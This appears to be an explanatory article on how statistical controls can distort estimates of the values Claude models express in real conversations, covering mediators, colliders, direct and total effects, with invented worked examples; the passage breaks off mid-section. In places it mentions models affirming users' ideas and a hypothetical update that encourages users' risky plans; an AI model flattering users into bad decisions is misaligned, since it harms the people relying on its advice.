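# When statistical controls distort estimates of the values a deployed AI model expresses

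## How values are measured in real conversations, and why analysts add controls

An AI model expresses values when it answers questions that have no single right answer. If someone asks whether to take a new job or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, the reply might favour security over adventure, or frankness over tact. Researchers look for these leanings in large collections of real conversations and compare models, partly because they hope to trace the differences back to decisions in training.

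People choose an AI model or use the one their subscription offers, rather than being assigned one at random, so the users of one model may bring different problems from the users of another. Analysts therefore compare models only among conversations that are alike in some respect, such as the task, the topic or the values the user expressed. Statisticians call a variable held constant in this way a control. Medicine and the social sciences routinely use controls, and a comparison without them can be badly wrong.

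A control can also distort the results. The model is one of the two parties in a conversation, so it may partly determine how the conversation goes, including what the user says later. An analyst who adjusts for something the model has influenced may erase a real difference between models or create a false one. The main real cases come from two studies of Claude, the family of models that the American company Anthropic develops and offers to the public through the Claude.ai website and app.

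### Labelling values in transcripts

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as a normative, rather than factual, consideration that guides how a model reasons about or arrives at a response. Suppose a user complains that a job does not match the role they were promised. A model that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the time to build new skills expresses "professional growth". The researchers judge this from the text of the replies and make no claim about the model's inner properties. An expressed value is therefore a normative consideration that a labeller finds stated or shown in a model's replies.

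The labeller is usually another language model. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the general procedure. The company's analysis tool, Anthropic Insights, has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. Researchers receive only these totals and descriptions, and the tool drops any group that is too small. Anthropic advises its research partners to treat the descriptions as interpretations, not objective measurements. The same caution applies to a label such as "warmth" or "career advice", because it is one model's reading of a text.

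For their 2025 study, Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations that users of Claude.ai's free and Pro plans held between February 18 and 25 of that year. About 91% of them were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each conversation called for, and the researchers kept the 308,210 (44%) that called for a good deal of it. They used a separate prompt to label each feature of interest.

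| Feature | Labelling model | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| AI values | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Values the assistant expresses or demonstrates, including those implied by how it frames or redirects a request |
| Human values | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only values that the user states outright |
| Response type | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | How the assistant engages with the user's values, in seven categories that include strong support, reframing and strong resistance |
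| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The main purpose of the conversation or the type of request |

The prompts for labelling AI values and human values both include the whole transcript, so the labeller sees the model's replies even when it is labelling the user's values. The human-values prompt directs it to the user's messages but does not restrict it to those written before the model's first reply. To protect privacy, the researchers counted a human value only if the user stated it, while an AI value could be implicit. The labeller accordingly found an average of 4.0 AI values and 1.48 human values per conversation, and no human values in 54.9% of conversations.

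The exercise produced 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 human values. A few service-minded AI values were common: helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, and transparency in 17.4%. Most of the others were rare and specific to certain contexts. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately when people asked for relationship advice, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology.

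The values Claude expressed also correlated with those the user expressed. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, both expressed the same value in 20.1% of conversations, compared with only 1.2% when Claude strongly resisted. Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of conversations and strongly supported the user in 28.2%.

Huang and colleagues established these patterns with chi-square tests, which compare how often two features occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. By default, the tool's privacy rules limited them to two features at a time. They could relate AI values to tasks or to human values, but in the main sample they could not relate AI values to human values within a given task. They therefore found that the model's values are associated with both the task and the user's values, but did not separate the two associations. An appendix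 compares Sonnet and Opus models, though this was not the study's main purpose.

### Three models and four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, made that comparison directly. The research team sorted the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones, then sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. According to The Decoder's news report *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 assigned the value labels.

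The labeller marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. It identified the user's values, the task and the topic the same way. The team then applied dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that replace a long list of items with a few summary scales, based on which items tend to occur together. Replies labelled "warm", for example, are often also labelled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate", so one scale can run from warmth to rigor.

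The analysis yielded four scales, which Anthropic calls axes. Deference vs. Caution contrasts accommodating what a person wants with guarding against harm. Warmth vs. Rigor contrasts encouragement with accuracy. Depth vs. Brevity contrasts explaining at length with doing only what the user asked, and Candor vs. Execution contrasts openness about uncertainty with a polished, confident result. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could both appear in one conversation, so the ends of an axis are not always true opposites.

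Each model's position on an axis is the average position of its conversations, measured in standard deviations (σ). The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14σ to deference | 0.09σ to deference | 0.24σ to caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17σ to warmth | 0.10σ to rigor | to rigor |
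| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14σ to brevity | 0.08σ to brevity | 0.23σ to depth |

Opus 4.7 leans towards candor on the remaining axis, and Opus 4.6 leans towards execution. Zero on each axis is the average of all the conversations in the sample, so a model that "leans warm" is warmer than that average but may not be warm by any outside standard. The labeller described Sonnet 4.6 as often affirming users' ideas, joking, and offering comfort without judgement. It described Opus 4.7 as pushing back on false assumptions and warning of risks that users had not asked about.

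Anthropic describes these differences as structured and detectable, but "small relative to the variation across conversations". The widest gap in the table is 0.38σ, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Deference vs. Caution. If positions roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be nearer the caution end than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Differences among the three models would account for about 3% of the variance on that axis.

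With about 103,000 conversations per model, the random error in each average is only about 0.003σ, assuming the conversations are independent. If a poorly chosen control shifted an estimate by 0.1σ, that systematic error would be as large as several of the differences in the table, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

Claude's values also varied by language: it expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and leaned most towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

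All these comparisons depend on the controls. Anthropic states that it controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values so that variation in users' requests, or in the way users phrased them, would not pass for variation in Claude's own values. How the controls enter the calculation is less clear. According to the post, the four axes explain 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder reports that they explain about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. That wording suggests that the team first removed the variation that task, topic and user values could predict, then built the axes from what was left.

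Neither account gives an equation or specifies how finely the team divided tasks and topics, or whether the user's values entered the analysis as hundreds of separate indicators or as some summary. Anthropic leaves the details of its method to a separate appendix. According to the post, the team labelled users by "the same process" as Claude, which suggests that the user's values came from the whole conversation, though the opening message may have been handled separately. Both accounts also omit the differences between models before adjustment, so readers cannot tell whether the controls increased, reduced or did not change Sonnet 4.6's 0.17σ lean towards warmth.

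### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a control helps or harms depends on what causes what. Analysts record this in a causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from each cause to its effect and never form a loop. A simple diagram for a winter road might be freezing night → icy road → skidding cars. Analysts also make a claim when they leave an arrow out. Here, the lack of an arrow from the skidding cars to the freezing night means that the skidding didn't make the night cold.

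A confounder is a common cause of the two things being compared. For example, people who own a walking stick die sooner, on average, than people who don't, mostly because old age makes people more likely both to buy a stick and to die. Analysts add controls to remove the effect of confounders. Here, controlling for age means comparing people of the same age, which removes much of the gap.

A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect. For example, someone who sets an earlier alarm catches an earlier bus and so gets to work on time. If an analyst compares only mornings on which that person caught the same bus, the alarm will seem to make no difference to punctuality, because the alarm helps by getting the person onto an earlier bus and the comparison holds the bus fixed.

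A collider is a variable with two or more causes. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. Across all the cars in a town, these two faults are largely unrelated. But looking only at the cars that will not start creates a close association between the faults, so a mechanic who finds petrol in one car's tank has good reason to suspect its battery.

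An analyst cannot determine from correlations alone whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, because both are correlated with the supposed cause and the outcome. The analyst needs other information to establish the direction of causation, often knowledge of which event happened first.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

An example with invented numbers illustrates the usual reason for adding controls. Suppose two models, A and B, each hold 1,000 conversations in which people ask for either personal advice or a contract review. A labeller records whether the model expresses warmth in each conversation.

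| Request | Model A: conversations | Model A: showing warmth | Model B: conversations | Model B: showing warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 700 | 560 (80%) | 300 | 255 (85%) |
| Contract review | 300 | 60 (20%) | 700 | 175 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1,000 | 430 (43%) |

On the raw totals, model A looks warmer than model B by 19 percentage points. Yet model B is five points warmer on both personal advice and contracts. Model A's lead comes entirely from its users, who mostly bring personal troubles, and both models are warmer in those conversations. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

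To control for the type of request, the analyst takes the difference between the models within each type and then averages those differences, weighting each type by its share of all the conversations. In symbols, with *t* for the type of request and *W* for a conversation that shows warmth:

adjusted difference = Σₜ P(*t*) × [P(*W* | B, *t*) − P(*W* | A, *t*)]

Here each type makes up half of the 2,000 conversations, so the result is ½ × (85 − 80) + ½ × (25 − 20) = 5 points in favour of model B. With dozens of tasks, topics and user values, many of the cells would be nearly empty, so analysts usually use regression instead. Regression estimates an adjusted difference from all the conversations at once, but it requires some assumptions about how the variables combine.

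Something similar could easily happen with real models. Anthropic drew equal numbers of conversations from each model in each language, so language cannot confound its comparison of models. Sonnet 4.6, for example, could not look warm merely because more of its users wrote in Hindi. But this sampling does not balance what people ask for within each language. If users asked Opus 4.7 for help with manuscripts and Sonnet 4.6 for help with heartbreak, a raw comparison would attribute warmth to Sonnet 4.6 that was due to the type of request.

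The same argument applies to users' values. If a model attracts people who value directness, directness will come up often in its conversations, and the 2025 study found that Claude often expresses the same value as the user it is supporting. An analyst who ignored this could attribute a value to the model that actually reflects who uses it.

### The user answers the model

The calculation for models A and B assumed that the type of request was settled before the model replied. That is plausible for a contract review, since the user probably pasted in the contract at the start. It is much less plausible for the values a user expresses over a whole conversation, because every message after the first follows a reply from the model and usually responds to it.

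Suppose the person with the business plan sends the same opening message to two models. One replies with praise and a joke, and the user, encouraged, writes about independence and a lifelong dream. The other lists ways the business could run out of money, and the user answers that they do want to be careful, for their family's sake. A labeller would record different user values for the two transcripts, though the user and the first message were identical. The task label might also differ if the friendly exchange drifted from reviewing the plan to discussing whether to quit a job. Anthropic's findings make this divergence plausible, because the behaviours that set its models apart include jokes, comfort, pushback and unprompted warnings, all of which invite a response.

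Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture whether the AI's value or the human's came first. They often assume that the model's values depend more on the user's than the reverse, because the human speaks first and the assistant is there to support them. This assumption is reasonable for the first exchange but harder to defend later in the conversation.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that talking to a model changes the priorities people report. For *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers assigned participants to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read fixed considerations generated by the same three models. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to advocate any value or recommend an action, but still report a temporary shift in participants' priorities towards personal concerns.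 The experiment measured what participants reported about themselves, rather than the values a labeller would find in their messages, so it does not measure how much users' expressed values change in ordinary conversations. However, it does make it hard to assume that those values stay constant. The values a user expresses over a whole conversation may be partly a cause of the model's replies and partly a result of them, and an analyst who adjusts for them as background treats them only as a cause.

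## Stating which effect the estimate is meant to capture

An analyst can read the question "does model B express more warmth than model A?" in several ways, and each calls for different controls. The person with the business plan, for example, grew more enthusiastic after a friendly reply and more careful after a critical one. If model B draws out enthusiasm and then responds to it warmly, whether that extra warmth belongs in the comparison depends on the reading. An analyst who holds the user's values fixed leaves it out, perhaps without noticing.

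In the simplest reading, the estimate is descriptive. It measures how much warmth appears in each model's conversations, given the users it happens to have, and raw totals are enough for this. In the other readings, the estimate is causal and measures what would change if the same people talked to a different model.

### Four effects of swapping the model

Statisticians express causal questions through potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible choice. Only one of these happens in a given conversation, because the conversation takes place with one model. Let *M* be the model used, *V* the values the user expresses over the whole transcript, and *Y* the values in the model's replies. For simplicity, *Y* is 1 if the replies show warmth and 0 if they don't.

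*Y*(b) is the warmth the model would show in a conversation if the user talked to model B, and *V*(b) is the values the user would express in that conversation. *Y*(b, *v*) is the warmth model B would show if those values were set to *v*. E is the average over all conversations.

| Effect of moving from A to B | Definition | Meaning in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[*Y*(b)] − E[*Y*(a)] | The same people send the same opening messages to B instead of A, and each conversation runs its course |
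| Controlled direct effect at *v* | E[*Y*(b, *v*)] − E[*Y*(a, *v*)] | Every user expresses the same values *v*, whichever model replies |
| Natural direct effect | E[*Y*(b, *V*(a))] − E[*Y*(a)] | B replies, but each user expresses what they would have expressed to A |
| Natural indirect effect | E[*Y*(a, *V*(b))] − E[*Y*(a)] | A replies, but each user expresses what B would have drawn out of them |

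These definitions come from epidemiology and computer science. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), Robins and Richardson trace the natural direct effect, which they call the "pure" direct effect, to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives the general definitions in the table but uses different letters.

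An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that users either talk about a lifelong dream or don't, and that the rates below are the same for all users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who talk about a dream | 20% | 60% |
| Warmth when the user talks about a dream | 50% | 80% |
| Warmth when the user does not | 30% | 40% |

Model A shows warmth in 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34% of conversations and model B in 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64%, so the total effect is 30 percentage points. The controlled direct effect is also 30 points if every user talks about a dream, but only 10 if nobody does. The natural direct effect compares the two models with users talking as they would to model A, which gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. The natural indirect effect keeps model A but has users talk as they would to model B, which gives (0.6 − 0.2) × (50 − 30)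 = 8 points.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 22 points, 8 short of the total effect. The gap arises because model B draws out more talk of dreams and also responds to such talk more strongly than model A does. Pearl shows that the total effect equals the natural direct effect of moving from A to B, minus the natural indirect effect of moving back from B to A. Here that indirect effect is (0.2 − 0.6) × (80 − 40) = −16 points, so the total is 14 − (−16) = 30. The direct and indirect effects of moving from A to B add up to the total effect in linear statistical models, where the AI model's influence does not depend on what the user says.

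One report could therefore put model B 14 points ahead and another 30 points ahead, and both could be right. A regression that adjusts for talk of dreams but gives the model a single coefficient would produce an estimate between 10 and 30 points, depending on how the conversations are distributed.

Natural effects are hard to measure because they depend on what a user would have said to model A, which nobody can observe while that user is talking to model B. Robins and Greenland prove that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in random order, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also show that the usual method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give a biased estimate. Randomly assigning users to models would therefore reveal the total effect but leave the direct effect uncertain. Language models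 offer one advantage over drugs, since a researcher can feed one model the user messages recorded with another.

An effect is direct only in relation to a named intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that if an analyst held every intermediate variable fixed, the direct effect would always be zero, and recommends the phrase "direct effect in relation to Z". If an analyst holds only the user's values fixed, model B may still appear warmer because its users stay longer and give it more chances to say something kind. A report should therefore name what it held fixed, for instance by calling the estimate "the direct effect in relation to user-expressed values".

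### What developers and users need to know

A developer has good reason to want the direct effect, because training changes how a model replies to a given text but does not directly change what people type. If a new model seems colder, the developer needs to know whether it answers the same request more coldly or merely receives colder requests. Anthropic describes its 2026 results on languages in similar terms: "Given the same kind of request", Claude leans towards warmth in some languages and towards rigor in others. The company hopes to trace such differences to particular data or stages of training, and including users' reactions in the estimate would make that harder.

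Pearl gives a legal example with the same structure. In a discrimination case, a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". The developer's question replaces the employee's sex with the model and the hiring decision with the reply.

Direct effects may also carry over better from one population to another. In another of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause some blood clots directly but prevent others by preventing pregnancy, which also causes clots. The total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, whereas the direct effect reflects a more stable biological relationship. A model's total effect similarly depends on who uses it and how they react. In the invented example, though, the direct effect is 10 points for one kind of user and 30 for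 the other, so the average direct effect would change with the audience too.

"The same request" is also ambiguous. It describes a direct effect only if it means everything the user says in the conversation. If it means just the opening message, holding it fixed is compatible with measuring the total effect, because the user writes that message before the model has done anything. The two effects are the same for the model's first reply, since the user has not yet reacted to anything, but they can differ from the second reply onwards, where controlling for the whole transcript matters most.

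The argument for estimating the total effect is that users experience whole conversations, including what the model leads them to say. A friend who gets people to open up and then comforts them is warmer, in the ordinary sense, than one who would be just as comforting but never gets them to open up. Someone choosing between the two models for a counselling service would want to know about the full 30-point difference. Telling them that the models differ by only 14 points "after controls" would mislead them.

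Pearl's main example shows that which effect to estimate depends on the decision being made. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. To find out whether the drug benefits patients with their present aspirin habits, researchers need the total effect. To decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin, they need the controlled direct effect at each level of aspirin use. A manufacturer that wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches needs the natural direct effect.

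The decisions that people might base on expressed values divide in much the same way.

| Decision | Most useful quantity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which training choice changed the replies | Direct effect in relation to user-expressed values | Training acts on replies to given text |
| Choosing which model to release or adopt | Total effect among the expected users | Their reactions will be part of normal use |
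| Monitoring a released model | Raw average, then total effect | The average shows what users meet; the total effect separates a changed model from a changed audience |
| Assessing harm to users | Total effect on the users themselves | Harm can come about through what the model leads people to think or do |

Anthropic suggests profiling a model's values before and after release to flag unexpected shifts. If an update makes a model encourage users' risky plans, users may respond by expressing increasing boldness, which the model then matches. An estimate that holds users' values fixed could miss much of the resulting shift in the model's values, which this monitoring should catch.

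Research on harm also needs a different outcome measure, because every effect defined above concerns values in the model's replies. A warm reply can help one person and flatter another into a bad decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not measured the impact on users. It proposes asking them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then correlating their answers with the values Claude expressed.

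### Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, the answer to a comparison between two models depends on the question being asked. In an appendix, they compare Claude 3 Opus with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using conversations from February 27 to March 6, 2025. They conclude that Opus is more "values-laden": it expresses more values, its users express more values, and it both supports and resists users' values more often. They then compare the models within two kinds of task and report that these tendencies "still persist".

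| Conversations | Strong support: Sonnet | Strong support: Opus | Strong resistance: Sonnet | Strong resistance: Opus | No user values: Sonnet | No user values: Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.4% | 43.8% | 2.1% | 9.5% | 37.2% | 19.1% |
| Creative writing | 37.2% | 58.7% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Software | 15.6% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

The claim holds for some of these tendencies but not others. Opus's lead over Sonnet in strong support grows from 15 points overall to more than 21 in creative writing, but Sonnet leads in software. Opus's higher rate of strong resistance does not persist in either task. Opus strongly resists more than four times as often as Sonnet overall, but slightly less often in creative writing and, as far as the labels show, never in software.

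The models' own expressed values fit the claim better. In software, the labeller found helpfulness in 17.5% of cases for Opus and 8.5% for Sonnet, and Opus's other leading values were also more frequent than in Sonnet. In creative writing, it found authenticity in 8.9% of cases for Opus and 2.6% for Sonnet, though professionalism was about equally frequent in both.

The last two columns suggest how much the mix of tasks matters. Overall, the share of conversations in which the user expressed no values was 18 points higher for Sonnet, but within each task the gap is 2 or 3 points. Much of the impression that Opus has "values-laden" conversations may therefore come from what people use it for. Huang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the overall gap, noting that academic papers made up 17.2% of Opus's tasks and creative writing 15.3%.

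Opus's overall resistance remains unexplained. If creative writing is 15.3% of its conversations and Opus strongly resists in 7.9% of those, creative writing contributes only about 1.2 of the 9.5 points, and software contributes nothing. The other 8.3 points must come from tasks where the paper gives no matched comparison. Opus may resist more than Sonnet on those tasks, or its users may make more requests that any Claude model would refuse. We can't tell which from the published figures.

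The small Opus sample adds to the doubt, with only 9,218 subjective conversations compared with 301,753 for Sonnet. About 1,400 of the Opus conversations would be creative writing, which gives the 7.9% figure a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points either way. The difference from Sonnet's 10.5% is therefore probably more than chance, and the gap in strong support certainly is.

The software figures are weaker evidence. The paper does not report how many Opus conversations concerned software, but there must have been fewer than for creative writing, which ranked higher. If there were 500, a true resistance rate of 0.3% would produce only one or two cases on average, and a sample could easily contain none. The study's privacy rules also removed features found in only one or a few conversations, which may partly explain the zero.

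The matching may also leave differences between the models' tasks. The tool grouped each model's tasks separately, and the researchers paired the groups that looked equivalent. For software, they paired Sonnet's "Specialized software development and technical implementation assistance" with Opus's "Assist with software development and technical debugging". A group with more debugging may leave less room for users to express values, or for a model to support them. Similarly, people who chose an older model for their fiction may have wanted different kinds of fiction from people who chose a newer one.

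If the opening message determines the task, these within-task figures are closer to a total effect than to a direct one, because users' later reactions can still differ between the two models. They describe how each model's conversations went for people who arrived with roughly similar purposes. Controlling for the values users expressed would again change which effect is being estimated.

### Defining the effect of a language

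Anthropic compared languages with the same method it used to compare models, but the two comparisons pose different problems. A company can assign a user to another model without changing the user or the opening message. Language comes from the user, and changing it changes the message itself. In ordinary data, messages in another language also usually come from different people, who differ in country, reasons for writing and what they consider polite.

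"The effect of Hindi rather than Russian" could therefore mean what happens when someone translates a message and sends both versions, or when a bilingual person writes about the same problem in each language, choosing their own words. It could also mean the whole difference between what Hindi speakers and Russian speakers experience on Claude.ai, including any difference that comes from the speakers themselves. Someone investigating gaps in training data would probably start with translation. Someone asking whether Claude serves two language communities equally well would also care about the whole difference.

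Experiments confirm that the definition of the effect matters. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the language of a prompt from the country the user claims to come from. When the country is held fixed, Claude shifts further towards collectivist values if the prompt is in the user's native language instead of English, while Google's Gemini shifts the opposite way. Another model in the audit responds to the declared country regardless of the language. Comparing translated prompts would find little difference in that model's answers, although they would still vary with where users say they live.

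The way a researcher asks the question also matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark built on structured scenarios, finds only minor shifts in models' cultural values between languages. It contrasts this with an earlier study by the same team, which used single questions about attitudes and found that changing the language moved the results more than changing the model's architecture did. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) falls in between, with moderate differences between English and Chinese in some models and on some dimensions, but no statistically significant difference in most cases.

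Researchers also cannot assume that a persona is a substitute for a native-language conversation. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares five ways of bringing a language into the same 600 advice questions, across 12 languages and eight models. The gap between persona prompting and native-language generation varies in size and direction with the language group and the linguistic feature. These features concern wording, not values, but the results show that two apparently similar ways of changing the language can change the text differently.

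The effect an analyst wants to estimate determines which controls make sense. Hindi, for example, has more and less respectful words for "you", so someone writing in Hindi has to choose a level of politeness that an English speaker can leave open. A labeller might record the respectful form as a user-expressed value such as respect. If the analyst wants the full effect of writing in Hindi, adjusting for that politeness would remove some of the effect, because the politeness is part of the language. Adjusting for it makes sense if the analyst instead wants to know how Claude treats equally polite users in different languages.

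## Drawing the causal diagram of a conversation and checking its arrows

Whether an analyst should adjust for the task, the topic or the user's values depends on what causes each of them. A causal diagram cannot contain loops, and the analyst can avoid them by drawing each message in the conversation separately, since no message can affect an earlier one. A diagram with one box for all the values the user expresses (*V*) and another for all the values in the model's replies (*Y*) would need arrows running both ways, because the user and the model respond to each other.

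### One conversation, turn by turn

Let *U* stand for the user's unmeasured disposition, meaning their temperament, beliefs and ways of writing. *V*₀ stands for the values in the user's opening message, *Y*₁ for the values in the model's first reply, *V*₁ for the values in the user's next message, and so on.

| Step | What happens | Arrows into this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user with disposition *U* has a task in mind | *U* → task |
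| 2 | The user picks a model *M*, or takes the one their plan offers | *U* → *M*, task → *M* |
| 3 | The user writes an opening message that expresses *V*₀ | *U* → *V*₀, task → *V*₀ |
| 4 | The model's first reply expresses *Y*₁ | *M* → *Y*₁, *V*₀ → *Y*₁, task → *Y*₁ |
| 5 | The user answers, expressing *V*₁ | *Y*₁ → *V*₁, *V*₀ → *V*₁, *U* → *V*₁, task → *V*₁ |
| 6 | The model's second reply expresses *Y*₂ | *M* → *Y*₂, and everything written so far → *Y*₂ |

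The last two steps repeat until the user stops writing.

The arrows left out of the table are assumptions too. There is no direct arrow from *U* to *Y*₁ because the model has access to the user's temperament only through the text it receives: the opening message, any attached files, and any saved instructions. An analyst could in principle examine all the text through which a user affects the first reply. Medical researchers rarely have this advantage, because a doctor may choose a treatment based on something about the patient that never reaches the records. The table also has no arrow from *M* to *V*₀, which rests on the less secure assumption that people write the same opening message whichever model they have picked.

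A label drawn from the whole transcript merges several rows of the table. User-expressed values *V* combine *V*₀, which the user expressed before the model replied, with *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, which the user expressed afterwards. The task label also merges rows, because Huang and colleagues' prompt asked one question about the entire conversation: "What task is the AI assistant in the conversation asked to perform?" A conversation that moves from one task to another gets a single answer covering both, and topics can change in the same way.

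Two conversations that Huang and colleagues labelled as examples show how much of *V* can come from later messages. Both are from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In one, the user opens with a bare greeting, and the model greets them back. The user then asks it to shorten a product title, and the model produces one that begins with "5pcs". The user returns with a second title and stricter rules, including a ban on numbers. The labeller recorded the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency, but the opening message contains none of these values and no task.

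In the other conversation, a user asks the model to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden under Islamic law. The model sets out both sides and recommends consulting a scholar. The user then declares that such trading is forbidden and asks for something "trustworthy". The labeller recorded "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence", and in its written reasoning it cited the user's "correction of the AI's more nuanced response". The opening message had already hinted at that conviction, but if the model had simply supplied the arguments, the user would have had nothing to correct and the labeller would have had less evidence for the label.

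### Which controls the diagram allows

The standard test for choosing controls is the back-door criterion, which *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains for working analysts. The criterion treats a diagram as a network of paths along which two variables can become correlated. Controlling for a mediator or a common cause blocks the path it lies on. A collider already blocks its path, but controlling for it opens the path, and controlling for one of its effects partly opens it.

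A back-door path between *M* and *Y* is one that begins with an arrow into *M*, such as *M* ← *U* → *V*₀ → *Y*₁. Paths like this make two models look different because of who uses them. A set of controls satisfies the back-door criterion if:

- it contains nothing that *M* affects, directly or through other variables; and
- it blocks every back-door path from *M* to *Y*.

When both conditions hold, an analyst can calculate the average outcome under model *m* from ordinary data:

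E[*Y*(*m*)] = Σ P(*z*) × E[*Y* | *m*, *z*]

The sum runs over every combination *z* of the controls. The adjusted comparison of models A and B used this formula to average over advice and contract requests, with the type of request as *z*.

Cinelli and colleagues show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient to follow the simpler rule in many textbooks, which is to adjust for what was settled before the treatment and leave out what came later. They classify the control in each of 18 small diagrams as good, neutral or bad for estimating a total effect. Most of their classes have a counterpart in conversations with AI models.

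| Verdict | Role of the control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Blocks a back-door path | The opening message; the task the user had in mind |
| Neutral, usually improves precision | Affects the replies but is unrelated to the choice of model | The topic, if every model's users bring the same topics |
| Neutral, may reduce precision | Follows from the model but has no bearing on the replies | How fast the text appears, if users don't react to it |
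| Bad, magnifies existing bias | Affects only the choice of model, while *U* remains unmeasured | The date on which the app changed its default model |
| Bad, blocks part of the effect | A mediator, or an effect of one | Values in the user's later messages |
| Bad, opens a false path | A collider, or an effect of one | The same later messages, which *U* and the model both influence |
| Bad, responds to the outcome | An effect of the replies | A user's rating; a label for how far the model supported the user |

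The opening message matches one of their diagrams exactly. *V*₀ does not cause the choice of model, so it isn't a confounder in the strict sense, but it lies on the path from *U* to the reply, and controlling for it closes that path. For the first reply, the analyst needs to control only for the full opening message and anything else the model received. A few value labels are a poorer substitute because they omit much of the message's content.

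From the second reply onwards, controlling for the opening message is no longer enough. Suppose two people send identical messages about a business plan, but one is a worrier who chose a model with a reputation for caution and who will mention the mortgage in the next message whatever the model says. The second reply will then express caution partly because of the user, along the path *M* ← *U* → *V*₁ → *Y*₂. Controlling for *V*₁ would block this path, but *V*₁ fails the first condition of the criterion because the model's first reply helped to produce it. The analyst therefore cannot get an unbiased estimate of the total effect with or without *V*₁. The best available option is to control for information from before the first reply that captures most of what matters about *U*.

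By the same test, task and topic are good controls if the analyst reads them from the opening message, but they are partly effects of the model if read from the transcript. This matters more when one category easily turns into another. A debugging session seldom becomes a short story, but "feedback on a plan" can easily become "career advice". Broad categories are therefore safer in this respect, although they do less to separate different kinds of request. Language causes less trouble because the user normally settles it in the opening message.

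Adjusting for information from before the conversation can still increase bias, and the date of a change in default model is an example. Many people keep whatever model the app gives them, so the date strongly affects which model they use and, over a few weeks, may affect little else. Adjusting for the date means comparing models only among people who used the app on the same date, where the remaining differences in model use come mostly from users' own preferences. Cinelli and colleagues show that, in a linear model with standardised variables, this adjustment multiplies any existing bias by 1/(1 − λ²), where λ is the strength of the date's effect on model use. With λ = 0.7, the bias nearly doubles.

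Free software such as dagitty can apply these rules to any diagram and list the acceptable sets of controls, but it cannot check whether the arrows are right. To check them, the analyst needs evidence about conversations, and experiments are the best source.

### Do models change what users write?

The clearest measurement comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) asked each of 2,059 people recruited online in December 2023 to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model silently rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which system they had. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

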